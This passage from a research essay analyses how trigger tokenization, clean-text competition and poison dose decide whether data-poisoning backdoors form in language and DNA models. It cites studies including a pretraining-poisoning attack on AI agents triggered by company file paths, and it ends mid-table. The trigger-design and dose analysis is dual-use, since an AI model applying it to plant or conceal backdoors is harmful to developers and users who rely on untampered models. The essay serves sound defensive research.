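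If a model treats "Umbrella" and "umbrella" as similar, ordinary text after one may still slightly weaken a backdoor triggered by the other. Backdoored models sometimes respond to lookalikes, which is why Souly and colleagues measured near-trigger accuracy. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful responses.

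### What the model has to learn

| Trigger | Example | What the model must link to the payload | Competing clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token | "_SolidGoldMagikarp" | That token | Text with the same token |
| A rare sequence of common tokens | "blorvane" as bl, or, van, e | The combination | Text with some of the pieces, for as long as the model relies on them |
| A sequence that ends in a very common token | "Quartz ledger:" | The combination, at the position of the colon | Text after any other colon, until the model uses the words before it |

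A model stores an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each token. If a trigger is one rare token, its embedding alone may be enough to carry the backdoor. Khilar cites an attack, TrojFM, that changed only the embeddings of the trigger's tokens and had an attack success rate of 93.5% to 98.3%. TrojFM's attacker controls the training, so this result doesn't show how many poisoned documents would have the same effect.

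Training on clean text also does little to change a rare token's embedding. Land and Bartolo explain that many models have separate input and output embeddings. In those models, a training step without the token doesn't change its input embedding, unless the developers use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly. The backdoor can still fade because the later layers change.

The exposure ratio ρ is the number of poisoned exposures divided by the number of clean occurrences of the token or combination of tokens the model uses to predict the payload. When a trigger splits into several tokens, ρ depends on how many of them the model uses. The table below assumes 250 poisoned occurrences of "blorvane" and invented but plausible counts for its pieces in a corpus of 260 billion tokens. The payload's probability is ρ/(1 + ρ), which is equivalent to the earlier formula.

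| Tokens the model uses | Clean occurrences | ρ | Probability of the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 100 million | 0.0000025 | 0.00025% |
| van, e | 20,000 | 0.0125 | 1.2% |
| or, van, e | 50 | 5 | 83% |
| bl, or, van, e | 0 | no competition | 100% |

A search for the whole string returns zero in every row, so it doesn't distinguish a useless trigger from an ideal one. But a model doesn't have to rely on the last token alone, as in the first row. Training corrects it whenever it predicts gibberish after an ordinary "e", and it needs the earlier tokens to predict both clean and poisoned text correctly. A common last token may therefore delay a backdoor more often than it prevents one.

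It is unclear where `<SUDO>` belongs in this scheme, since that depends on how the tokenizer in the 72 pretraining runs split it. A string's appearance doesn't reliably show how it will be tokenized. Land and Bartolo found that the Gemma and Yi vocabularies had dedicated tokens for HTML tags that the tokenizers never produced, because an earlier step split the tags first.

The number of tokens in a trigger seems to have little consistent effect on how well it works. Shen and colleagues compared triggers of different lengths in BERT and found no steady trend. On Amazon reviews, the triggers with four and eight tokens worked best and those with three and five worked worst. On Twitter data, the single-token trigger "Instrumentalist" was among the best. The triggers also differed in their words, which could hide a small effect of length.

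### How attention joins the pieces

A transformer predicts the next token from its internal state at the last position in the text. At first this state represents only the last token. Attention then adds information copied from earlier positions. A trigger that ends in a colon can work only if attention copies information about the words before the colon to the colon's position.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced this process in the 8-billion-parameter GAPERON model. The tokenizer splits each of the three Latin words in its French trigger into three tokens. The team replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise, which returned the output to English, and then restored the original state at the last position, one layer at a time. They found that the trigger's information reaches that position mainly between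 layers 3 and 7 of 32. Many attention heads (the parallel units that copy it there) contribute, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. From layer 28 on, damaging the first eight tokens' positions had little effect, while damaging the ninth disabled the trigger.

Kulumba and colleagues also changed the order of the trigger's parts. When they shuffled all nine tokens, only 12% of prompts made the model favour French, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. Reordering whole words had much less effect: four of the five other word orders succeeded at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, complete reversal, succeeded 69.8% of the time. The model apparently assembles each word from its tokens and then responds to the three words in almost any order. Clean text that contains only the same fragments should therefore hardly weaken such a trigger.

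This is good evidence that attention can make a trigger work even when its tokens also appear in other text, though the model had seen 25,600 poisoned samples of it. It isn't known whether 250 would teach a model to combine nine tokens as reliably. A model may already have some of the circuitry it needs. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten most important heads for the trigger with the ten most important for ordinary output language in GAPERON models of three sizes. The reported overlap corresponds to three to six shared heads. A payload unrelated to anything the model already does might take more examples.

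Other models also seem to rely on part of a trigger. Khilar's method ranks all 49,152 tokens in a vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning changed early layers' responses to them, and it ranked "ledger" first for the trigger "Quartz ledger:". However, the method discards punctuation and short fragments, so it could not have identified the colon. The changes it detects also aren't the backdoor's mechanism, since restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the ASR at 97%. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that attention in backdoored BERT models concentrates on the trigger, but it counted the pieces of a split trigger as one token, which hides any differences between them.

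### Parts of "James Bond"

The clearest measurements of how parts of a trigger affect a model come from Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*. They fine-tuned three models on ten tasks of about 500 examples each and put the two-token trigger "James Bond" into 150 examples with wrong labels. They tested the whole trigger, each half, and versions with other words in between. They used "Tom Jerry", which was never a trigger in these runs, to measure how often the models produce the attacker's label without the trigger. The baseline comes from a separate set of runs.

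| Text inserted | Llama 3.2-3B | Qwen 2.5-3B | Gemma 2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.76% | 86.43% | 98.26% |
| "James" | 42.73% | 43.21% | 49.86% |
| "Bond" | 40.76% | 41.82% | 47.32% |
| One token between the two | 74.28% | 78.19% | 90.56% |
| Two tokens between | 50.00% | 54.28% | 70.24% |
| Twenty tokens between | 43.72% | 47.03% | 50.12% |
| "Tom Jerry" (baseline) | 19.87% | 18.76% | 20.11% |

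In Llama, "James" raises the rate by about 23 percentage points over the baseline and "Bond" by about 21. These add up to 44, but the whole trigger raises the rate by 67, so the model responds to the combination as well as to each half. When twenty tokens separate the two words, the combination adds almost nothing, and the rate is about the same as for "James" alone.

Reversing the words to "Bond James" also cut the ASR sharply, unlike most word orders in GAPERON. This may be because each Latin word was strong evidence of the trigger by itself, whereas James and Bond are ordinary names. The experiments also differ in training stage, payload and number of poisoned examples, so this is a guess.

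The rest of the poisoned data also affects what a model conditions on. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues added two more triggers with similar embeddings, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", the ASR of "James" alone in Llama rose to 70.90%. The ASR was 86.43% when twenty tokens separated "James" and "Bond". The model had learned a broader rule that more ordinary text would match.

In a pretraining corpus, every ordinary sentence about somebody called James would train the model against responding to "James" alone. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples provides very few such corrections. The rates for the two halves are therefore probably higher than they would be after pretraining, where clean text would either teach the model to respond only to the whole phrase or weaken the backdoor.

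### Tokens that training text hardly contains

Some tokens in the vocabulary have almost no clean occurrences. Land and Bartolo call them under-trained. They arise because developers build the tokenizer on a separate, usually smaller, sample of text, and a username that is common in that sample may barely appear in the training corpus. BPE also keeps the intermediate pieces of longer tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both "_TheNitromeFan" and "_TheNitrome", which the tokenizer uses mainly to build the longer token.

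Land and Bartolo looked for unusual embeddings and then prompted each model to repeat the suspicious tokens. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary met this test. GPT-NeoX had 10 confirmed tokens and OLMo v1.7 had 178, although the two models use the same tokenizer and differ in their training data. So a token's rarity depends on both the tokenizer and the corpus.

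For an under-trained token, 250 poisoned documents could provide nearly all of its training. No published study appears to have tested whether a backdoor triggered by such a token would need fewer documents than usual. A gibberish payload would make a poor test, because under-trained tokens can cause garbled output even in unpoisoned models. Developers can also find these tokens by examining the model's weights, without knowing of any attack.

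Reserved tokens can occur in clean training data. Land and Bartolo expected certain control markers to be completely untrained, but models had evidently been trained on them, probably because code and guides about language models quote the markers as ordinary text.

Later work has used broader definitions. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li et al. (2024) analysed 7,895 "glitch tokens", a general name for tokens that cause strange behaviour. Tang and colleagues tested whether models could repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed at least one test for 17.17% of its vocabulary, and Qwen3.8-27B for 11.86%. A model can be well trained on a frequent word and still miscount its letters, so these shares don't mean that under-training has become far more common since 2024.

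### Larger vocabularies and changed tokenizers

The ten models that Tang and colleagues tested have vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary encodes the same text in fewer tokens, so D falls and f rises, but the number of clean occurrences, fD, stays the same, as does the number of poisoned ones. The simple formula therefore predicts no change for the whole string.

A larger vocabulary can change the tokens a trigger is split into. If it includes the merge van + e, "blorvane" ends in the token "vane" instead of "e", and the last token's clean occurrences fall from 100 million to 20,000 by the invented counts above. The model then has less to unlearn before it connects the trigger with the payload, but it has also trained on far fewer occurrences of "vane" and may need more examples to learn anything about it. There is no good basis for saying which of these opposing effects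 is larger. Neither should matter much for an everyday word like "umbrella", since its ordinary uses contradict the poison whether it is one token or two.

No published experiment appears to have varied the vocabulary or the tokenizer while holding the poison count fixed. The DNA models of Koilakos and colleagues use six-letter tokens and provide evidence about common tokens, but not about the effect of changing the tokenizer. A direct test would train the same model on the same documents with two tokenizers and use a poison count near the threshold, where a small difference would show.

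*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) compared strings that just made it into a vocabulary with otherwise similar strings that just missed. Being a single token made a string up to 17 times more probable in small models and about 2.7 times more probable in models with 850 million parameters. These results measure how likely a model is to produce a string, so they are more relevant to a backdoor's payload than to its trigger. But they show that the way a string is split into tokens can by itself change what a model learns from the same text.

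Changing the tokenizer after training splits familiar strings into pieces the model isn't used to. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merges that produce glitch tokens, about 37% of those tokens in Llama and 41% in Qwen began to pass the tests, but 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal tokens began to fail. One that failed was "Infrastructure", which went from one token to three. A trigger might stop working in the same way, but they also cite several studies in which models performed well with unusual splits, and none of these experiments involved a backdoor.

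## The DNA model in which a common token blocked a backdoor

A very rare trigger can still end in a very common token, like the colon in "Quartz ledger:". Koilakos and colleagues used such a trigger when pretraining a DNA model, and the backdoor failed, which they attribute to the common last token. Their measurements fit this explanation for the trigger that failed, but by the same reasoning, two triggers that worked should have failed too.

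DNA is a chain of four chemical units, written A, C, G and T, and a model can learn to predict the next letters of a genome much as it learns to predict the next words of a text. Koilakos and colleagues trained two kinds of model from scratch. Their version of Evo 2 has 100 million parameters and uses one letter per token, while their GENERator has 800 million parameters and uses six. GENERator's vocabulary therefore consists of the 4^6 = 4,096 possible six-letter blocks and a few special markers.

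### Three triggers in two models

The triggers range from natural to artificial. The TATA box is a short sequence near the start of many genes that helps the cell begin reading them. The CTCF site is where the protein CTCF attaches to DNA and helps insulate one stretch of a chromosome from the next. A nullomer is a sequence that doesn't appear in the training data, like "blorvane" in the earlier examples.

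Koilakos and colleagues made each poisoned example by taking a long window of real DNA, inserting the trigger at a random position and overwriting the next 1,000 to 2,000 letters with a payload. For the TATA and CTCF triggers, the payload was an unbroken run of the letter A. GENERator needs triggers whose length is a multiple of six, so its TATA trigger is the last 12 letters of the 14-letter one used for Evo 2. The table gives the number of clean occurrences of the complete trigger.

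| Trigger | Tokens in Evo 2 | Clean occurrences for Evo 2 | Tokens in GENERator | Clean occurrences for GENERator | Did the backdoor work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TATA box | 14 | 17 | 2 | 462, all removed | Only in Evo 2 |
| CTCF site | 19 | 3 | 3 | 2, both removed | In both |
| Nullomer | 20 | 0 | 4 | 0 | In both |

The five backdoors that worked needed poison in at most about 1% of the training windows. The TATA backdoor in GENERator failed even at 2%.

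Koilakos and colleagues added poison at an increasing rate, so checkpoints from a single run cover a range of doses. An earlier version of their paper gives figures for the TATA trigger in Evo 2. The numbers of poisoned windows below are calculated from the reported shares and the batch size of 288 windows.

| Batches of training | Poisoned share of windows so far | Poisoned windows so far | Triggered prompts that produced the exact payload |
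|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35% | 1,000 | none |
| 2,000 | 0.69% | 4,000 | 54% |
| 3,000 | 1.04% | 9,000 | 96% |
| 4,000 | 1.39% | 16,000 | 100% |

Evo 2 seems to have needed thousands of poisoned windows, whereas 250 documents were enough to backdoor the language models of Souly and colleagues. Koilakos and colleagues suggest that a single DNA letter carries little information and that genomes contain many sequences resembling the trigger, so the model needs more repetition to distinguish the trigger from them. After 1,000 batches, Evo 2 may also not have learned enough about DNA to pick up the rule. We can't tell from this run which explanation is right, because the poisoned share, the poison count and the amount of training all rose together. For the same reason, the run doesn't show that 1% would be the threshold in a larger corpus.

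The schedule also put most of the poison late in training, so little clean data followed it. Koilakos and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the attacker, which makes the backdoor's failure in GENERator more surprising.

### Counting the last token

GENERator's tokenizer splits the TATA trigger into ACGCCT and ATATAT. ATATAT is the third most frequent token in the training data, with about 31 million occurrences, or one in every 710 tokens. The model trained on 1.34 million windows, so a 2% dose is about 27,000 poisoned exposures. ATATAT appeared in clean DNA about 1,150 times for each poisoned exposure.

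None of those clean occurrences came directly after ACGCCT, because Koilakos and colleagues had removed every clean window that contained the pair. The removal probably made little difference, since the formula N/(N + fD) would still give the payload a probability of 98% after the complete trigger if all 462 clean occurrences of the pair had been left in. The same 12 letters could also remain in the data with the token boundaries in different places, but the model would then receive different tokens. If clean text did block this backdoor, the competition must have come from occurrences of ATATAT after other tokens.

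Koilakos and colleagues measure this competition with the exposure ratio ρ, counting only clean occurrences of the trigger's last token.

For the TATA trigger, ρ is 8.7 × 10⁻⁴. For GENERator's other two triggers, it is 4.46 × 10⁻³ and 3.94 × 10⁻³, about five times higher.

Those two triggers didn't end in rare tokens, so the comparison is between one extremely common token and two ordinary ones. If the number of poisoned exposures was 27,000 for them too, their last tokens occurred about 6 and 7 million times. GENERator trained on about 22 billion tokens, an average of 5.4 million occurrences for each token in its vocabulary. Koilakos and colleagues may have used a smaller dose for these ratios, because they define ρ at the dose where a backdoor levels off. At a 1% dose, the counts would be about 3 million, still not far below average. They describe a gap of three orders of magnitude between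 the last tokens, but this fits only the tokens' ranks in the frequency list.

Koilakos and colleagues tested how much each half of the TATA trigger matters by replacing one token at a time with others of similar frequency. They measured the change in the model's next-token prediction using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Replacing ATATAT changed the prediction by 0.295 nats, and replacing ACGCCT changed it by 0.107 nats.

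The last token therefore had the larger effect, as their explanation requires. But they ran this test on the clean model, so it shows how GENERator normally processes the sequence, not what the poison changed. ACGCCT also had more than a third of the effect of ATATAT, so its effect wasn't negligible.

They also measured the probability that each poisoned model assigned to the payload's first token directly after the trigger. This is a better test than generated text alone, because their sampling settings for GENERator discard improbable tokens and could have hidden a weak backdoor. The probability was 0.0021 for the TATA trigger, compared with 0.999 and 0.998 for the other two, so the TATA backdoor was practically absent rather than just weak.

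### Why counts alone can't explain the result

If GENERator predicted only from the last token, ATATAT, it would give the payload's first token, AAAAAA, a probability of about 0.25%. AAAAAA follows ATATAT about 50,000 times in the clean data, or 0.16% of the time, and the poison adds 27,000 more cases. The poisoned model gave AAAAAA a probability of 0.21%, which is close to what it would give if it didn't use ACGCCT. However, a model that had learned nothing from the poison would give about 0.16%, which is also close.

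If this explanation is right, more poisoned data would hardly have helped. Even if all 1.34 million training windows had contained the trigger, the payload's probability after ATATAT would have been only about 4%.

The same calculation fails for the other triggers. It predicts a probability of about 0.4% for their payloads from the last token alone, but the models gave them more than 99%. GENERator must have used earlier tokens in the CTCF trigger and the nullomer. The difference in ρ can therefore matter only indirectly, by affecting whether the model learns to use those earlier tokens.

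The rarity of the combinations also doesn't explain why the model learned the backdoor for some triggers but not for the TATA box. There are about 16.8 million possible pairs of tokens, so an average pair appears only about 1,300 times in 22 billion tokens. A trigger's last two tokens are therefore usually enough to distinguish 27,000 poisoned examples from clean ones. The TATA trigger consists of only two tokens, which never appeared together in clean text, so a model that conditioned on two tokens should have learned this backdoor as well.

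The common last token may only have delayed the backdoor, as it could with "blorvane". The thousand or so clean occurrences of ATATAT per poisoned example would undo any response to that token alone, but not the response to the combination, so the outcome would depend on how quickly the latter builds up.

Studies of ordinary language models suggest that they learn short combinations before long ones. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the predictions of more than 1,400 checkpoints with counts of word sequences. Early in training, the predictions tracked the overall frequency of each word most closely. Later they tracked its frequency after the previous word, then after the previous two, and so on up to sequences of five words. The pattern held for transformers and two other architectures.

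*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) proves that, in a simplified transformer, the gradient is almost zero near solutions that use too few of the preceding tokens. Training can therefore get stuck near such a solution for a long time. The proof covers a task in which the model has to work out frequencies from the prompt, so it is only an analogy for GENERator.

If delay explains the result, the TATA backdoor might have appeared with more training. GENERator's run ended after 7,000 steps, and most of the poison came late in the run. The experiment therefore can't show whether the backdoor needed more time or would never have formed.

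### The same trigger in Evo 2

Evo 2 is the clearest evidence against a simple rule about the last token. Its TATA trigger ends in the letter T, which makes up roughly a quarter of all DNA. After 3,000 batches, training had included about 1.8 billion clean Ts and 9,000 poisoned triggers, so ρ was about 5 × 10⁻⁶. That is about 1/170 of the ratio at which GENERator failed, yet the backdoor worked on 96% of triggered prompts.

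A single letter may be too small a unit for a fair comparison, but the two models can also be compared on the last six letters of the trigger, which are ATATAT in both. If this sequence was as frequent in Evo 2's data as in GENERator's, Evo 2 had been trained on about 10 million occurrences of it by then, and ρ for it was about 9 × 10⁻⁴. That is almost exactly GENERator's ratio, yet the two models had opposite results. The frequency is a guess, because Evo 2's data also included bacteria and other microbes, whose DNA has a different composition.

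The difference may come from what each model has to learn to predict ordinary DNA. One preceding letter gives Evo 2 almost no information about the next, so it has to learn to combine many letters, and the same mechanism can recognise a trigger. A GENERator token contains six letters, so the last token alone is a fairly good basis for prediction.

The architectures also differ. GENERator is a transformer, whereas most of Evo 2's layers use convolutions, which combine each position with its neighbours through learned filters. In *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (2025), Ku, Nguyen and colleagues describe filters that are by default 7 tokens long in some layers and 128 in others, and a third type that can span the whole input. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) notes that the short filters capture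 patterns among neighbouring tokens. If the small Evo 2 model used similar lengths, a single filter of about 128 tokens could cover the entire 14-letter trigger. A transformer has to learn which earlier positions to attend to, though GENERator learned to do this for two triggers.

#### Near-triggers

A fine-tuning experiment supports the idea that Evo 2 learns the whole string and not just its ending. Koilakos and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version on 50,000 sequences, of which 17,196 overlapped CTCF sites. Poisoning 5% to 10% of the overlapping sequences (860 to 1,720) created a backdoor. It fired almost exclusively after the exact 19-letter trigger, even though the test prompts included natural sequences that differed from it by up to five letters.

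This is also the DNA result closest to a test of competing clean text. The training data still contained more than 15,000 clean sequences with CTCF sites, and many of them presumably included a near-trigger followed by ordinary DNA. These clean sequences outnumbered the poisoned ones by at least nine to one but didn't prevent the backdoor. The model may have learned from them to respond only to the exact trigger.

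Changing one letter of the TATA trigger alters one of its 14 tokens in Evo 2, but one of only two in GENERator. Koilakos and colleagues tested near-triggers with one or two letters changed in both pretrained models. The activation rates aren't directly comparable because the same change removes much more of the trigger for GENERator. Moving the trigger by a single letter can remove even more, since GENERator may then receive none of the original tokens even though every letter is present.

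### Trigger length and the missing control

The TATA trigger differed from the others in length as well as in its last token. It has two tokens in GENERator, while the CTCF trigger has three and the nullomer has four. A longer trigger gives the model more ways to recognise it. Three tokens form three pairs and four tokens form six, and most of these pairs are probably rare in clean DNA. The TATA trigger has only one pair, so the model has to learn that combination. Length could therefore explain the failure as well as ρ can. The payload can't explain the difference between the TATA and CTCF triggers, at least, because both used a run of A.

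Three triggers are too few to locate a threshold for ρ. If there is one, it could lie anywhere between 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.94 × 10⁻³, and it might differ for triggers of other lengths. Each result also appears to come from a single training run, so it is unknown how much the outcome varies by chance.

A better test would change ρ and keep the trigger the same. At a dose of 10%, the TATA trigger would have about 134,000 poisoned exposures and a ρ of 4.3 × 10⁻³, which is between the values for the two triggers that worked. If the backdoor still failed, that would be evidence against the explanation based on ρ. To test the effect of trigger length, researchers could put two more tokens in front of the same pair, so that the trigger still ended in ATATAT.

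*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) used this kind of control on models that describe computer code. Its triggers were copies of one line of code that differed in only one token, and these tokens each appeared in between 0.1% and 1% of the samples. A separate experiment varied the trigger's length by adding tokens of similar frequency. For one model, CodeT5+, token frequency had no statistically significant relation to the attack success rate (p = 0.28). Every trigger worked on this model more than 88% of the time, so there was little variation to explain, and none of the tokens was nearly as common as "return", which appears in 77% of the samples.

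The effect of the tokenizer can also be tested. In *GENERator*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise identical DNA models with tokens of one to eight letters and found that six-letter tokens gave the best predictions. Planting the TATA trigger in both the one-letter and six-letter versions and comparing them would avoid the differences in architecture and training data that complicate the comparison with Evo 2. The two versions would still differ in how much DNA fits into the model's input, because the same number of tokens covers six times as many letters in the six-letter version.

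### What carries over to text

Koilakos and colleagues call the TATA trigger "the genomic equivalent of selecting a common word." The comparison is imprecise because a common word such as "umbrella" has millions of clean occurrences that directly contradict the poison, while the full TATA trigger had none in GENERator's training data. The trigger's closest equivalent in text is a rare phrase that ends in a comma. The common last token would stop such a phrase from working as a trigger only if the model failed to use the words before it.

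Some features of DNA make such a failure more likely. *When repeats drive the vocabulary* (2025) points out that the genomes of plants and animals contain many repeated sequences, some in very large numbers of copies. ATATAT is a repeat of two letters, and many of its occurrences are probably part of longer runs of the same pattern. In such a run, the last token is enough to predict the next one. In text, the same is true of a row of dashes but not of most words.

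Text also gives a model more practice at combining tokens than DNA does. A tokenizer usually splits an uncommon word into the same pieces wherever it appears in the same form, so the model benefits from learning that those pieces belong together. GENERator's tokenizer cuts DNA every six letters regardless of meaning, so it can split a recurring stretch in six different ways, depending on where the stretch starts. This may make stable combinations harder to learn, although no one has measured the effect on backdoors. Wu and colleagues warn that conclusions from language models don't necessarily transfer to DNA models of this type, and findings from these DNA models may not apply to language models either.

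An average token in a vocabulary of 100,000 makes up a much smaller share of the text than one of GENERator's 4,096, but it can still occur more often if the corpus is large enough. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, it would occur 150 million times, about five times as often as ATATAT did in GENERator's training data.

If ρ for the trigger's last token decided whether a backdoor worked in text models, larger corpora would protect much more than the experiments with rare triggers suggest. Koilakos and colleagues set the dose as a share of the training data, so ρ stays constant as the corpus grows. But a fixed 250 documents would become too few in a large corpus, even for an invented phrase, unless its last token was also rare.

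The available evidence from language models suggests the opposite. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) compared an ordinary transformer with one that could use only the current token. The restricted model reproduced much more closely how often each token follows another, so a model that can use more context evidently departs from those simple counts.

The 72 models that Souly and colleagues pretrained are also hard to reconcile with a general threshold. With 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens, `<SUDO>` would reach the ρ of the failed TATA trigger only if its last token occurred no more than about once per million tokens. The last token could be that rare if the tokenizer produced an unusual piece, but this is unlikely if it made the closing bracket a separate token.

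GAPERON provides a closer comparison because it had nearly the same number of poisoned examples as GENERator, 25,600 for each trigger. If the last token of the French trigger that Kulumba and colleagues studied made up only one in 100,000 tokens, it would have 40 million clean occurrences in the 4 trillion tokens used for the 8-billion-parameter model. ρ would then be 6.4 × 10⁻⁴, lower than for the TATA trigger. The French trigger's backdoor worked on 98.9% of documents.

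## Why triggers made of ordinary words can still work

The French trigger in GAPERON works because the model responds to a combination of tokens, so clean text with only some of them barely interferes. Everyday words can also form a trigger with few clean occurrences if the words seldom appear together, or if a common word is used in a setting where it seldom appears in ordinary text. A trigger can also be a family of strings that share a feature, such as file paths that contain a certain name.

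### Rare combinations of common words

Suppose "umbrella" and "senate" each appear once per million tokens, and each is a single token. If words occurred independently of one another, the frequency of "umbrella senate" would be the product of the two words' frequencies. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the phrase should therefore appear

f₁ · f₂ · D = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 15 × 10¹² = 15 times,

although each word appears 15 million times. With 250 poisoned occurrences, the formula N/(N + fD) gives the payload a probability of 94% after the phrase, compared with 0.002% after "umbrella" alone.

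This advantage disappears quickly for more common words. If each word appears once per 10,000 tokens, the expected count is 150,000 and the probability falls to 0.2%.

The count also depends on how close together the words have to be. If a model responded whenever both words appeared anywhere in a document of 1,000 tokens, about 15,000 of the corpus's 15 billion documents would contradict the poisoned ones.

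In real text, words don't occur independently. In *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing*, Manning and Schütze (1999) define a collocation as an expression that corresponds to a "conventional way of saying things", such as "strong tea" or "weapons of mass destruction". For some pairs, the difference from chance is small. In their lecture slides *Hypothesis Testing I*, Boyd-Graber and Paul report 8 occurrences of "new companies" among 14.3 million word pairs, where about 5 would be expected if the two words were independent.

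The gap between actual and chance counts is much larger for names. If "University" and "Washington" each made up one in 10,000 tokens of RedPajama, and "of" made up 3%, we would expect "University of Washington" to appear about 400 times by chance, but it appears 2.3 million times.

Some combinations of words are more common than chance predicts, but others are rarer. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) reports how often certain words appear, alone and together, in collections of instructions for chat models. Assuming each count is a number of instructions, "following", "given" and "sentence" appear in 4,585, 5,425 and 3,792 of the 52,000 instructions in a collection called Alpaca. If the words occurred independently, about 35 instructions would contain all three, but 128 do. By the same calculation, about 16 requests in a collection of 20,000 programming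 requests would contain "python", "query" and "javascript". None do, presumably because a request rarely concerns two programming languages.

A guess based on word frequencies can therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands, and searching for the phrase itself is much more reliable.

"Umbrella senate" looks less suspicious than "blorvane", but hardly anyone will type it by chance either.

### Strings that are common only in some places

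An attacker who relies on unsuspecting users to set off the backdoor needs a trigger that is rare in the training corpus but common where people use the model. A common word could meet both conditions if it appears in an unusual setting, such as the fixed position used for "director" in the film-review experiments.

When a trigger is a family of strings, the clean occurrences of all its members contradict the poison. Suppose 10,000 different file paths contain a company's name and each appears once in a corpus. A search for any one path finds a single clean occurrence, but if the trigger is any path containing the name, the corpus has 10,000 examples that contradict the poison. Such a backdoor can, however, respond to paths that the attacker has never seen.

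*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a family of this kind, consisting of file paths that contain a company's name. These paths would appear naturally in requests from people who work on that company's machines. The paper also tested a rare string of punctuation marks for comparison. The payload was a specific harmful action by an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer.

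They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent through three more stages of training on clean data. For each trigger they used about 1,000 prompts, made 32 attempts at each, and counted a prompt as a success if at least one attempt produced the payload. The table gives the average of three training runs after the last stage, with the lowest and highest in parentheses.

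| Model | File paths with the company's name | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

In the largest model, the success rate per attempt was 50.9% for the paths and 1.8% for the rare string. If the 1.8% applied equally to every prompt, at least one of 32 independent attempts would succeed on about 44% of prompts. The observed share was 10.5%, so the rare string must have worked fairly often on a few prompts and almost never on the rest.

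After the first stage of clean training, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% for new paths and 92.2% for those in the poisoned documents. The model had evidently learned something the paths have in common rather than a list of individual paths.

### Whether the result contradicts dilution

The trigger made of paths did far better than the one that ordinary text doesn't contain. Competition would predict the reverse if the paths were common in the training corpus. They are ordinary on the company's machines, but the paper doesn't report how often they appear in the corpus.

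At this dose, poisoned occurrences probably far outnumbered clean ones. In the same paper's runs at lower doses, 50,000 poisoned documents made up 0.01% of a corpus of this size, so 0.1% is about 500,000 documents, or one per 200,000 tokens. To match them, paths with this company's name would have to appear five times per million tokens of clean text, about three times as often as "University of Washington" appears in RedPajama. That is very unlikely for file paths in web text. The name alone may be much more common, for example in news articles, but it would seldom be part of a path.

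If such paths appeared once per 10 million tokens, the corpus would contain 10,000 clean occurrences. The exposure ratio ρ would be 50, and the formula would give the payload a probability of 98%. The result is therefore compatible with dilution by competition, because clean occurrences were probably very rare compared with poisoned ones.

Under the same assumption, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would contain 1.5 million clean occurrences of the trigger. An attacker who still poisoned 0.1% of the corpus would need 75 million documents and would keep ρ at 50. If the number of poisoned documents stayed at 500,000, the clean occurrences would dilute even this successful attack, lowering the payload's probability to 25%.

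The researchers also tested the two triggers with different kinds of prompts, so the gap between them is hard to attribute to the triggers themselves. The path prompts asked the agent to set something up, and the path was part of the request. The rare-string prompts asked for routine tasks such as finding files, and the string appeared in unrelated text after the request. The researchers had removed any routine tasks that might have prompted the harmful action without a trigger. A setup request may give an agent that has learned the action more opportunities to take it.

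The rare string's position in the prompt made little difference. Inserting it at a random point in the task itself gave the largest model a success rate of 12.5% instead of 10.5%. The type of task is therefore a more likely explanation than the surrounding text, but no test used the same tasks for both triggers.

In the controls, unpoisoned models never produced the payload, with or without a trigger, and poisoned agents almost never did so on routine tasks without one. But the researchers didn't give the poisoned agents the same setup requests with another company's name in the path, so some of the 92.7% could come from a broader response to setup requests that mention a path.

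The kind of poisoned document mattered at least as much as the trigger. The figures so far are for the more effective of two kinds. With the other kind, at the same dose and model size, success was 3.2% for the paths and 0.0% for the rare string. The paths' success rate can't depend on their frequency alone, because it was 92.7% with one kind of document and 3.2% with the other.

### Where 250 documents were too few

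The researchers also tried much lower doses, with one training run for each. In these runs, the models with 600 million and 1.7 billion parameters were trained on smaller corpora than in the main experiment. The table again shows the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded after the last stage of training. A dash means the paper reports no such run.

| Poisoned documents | Trigger | 600 million parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
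|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Rare string | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 250 | File paths | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | Rare string | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 2,500 | File paths | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 50,000 | Rare string | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

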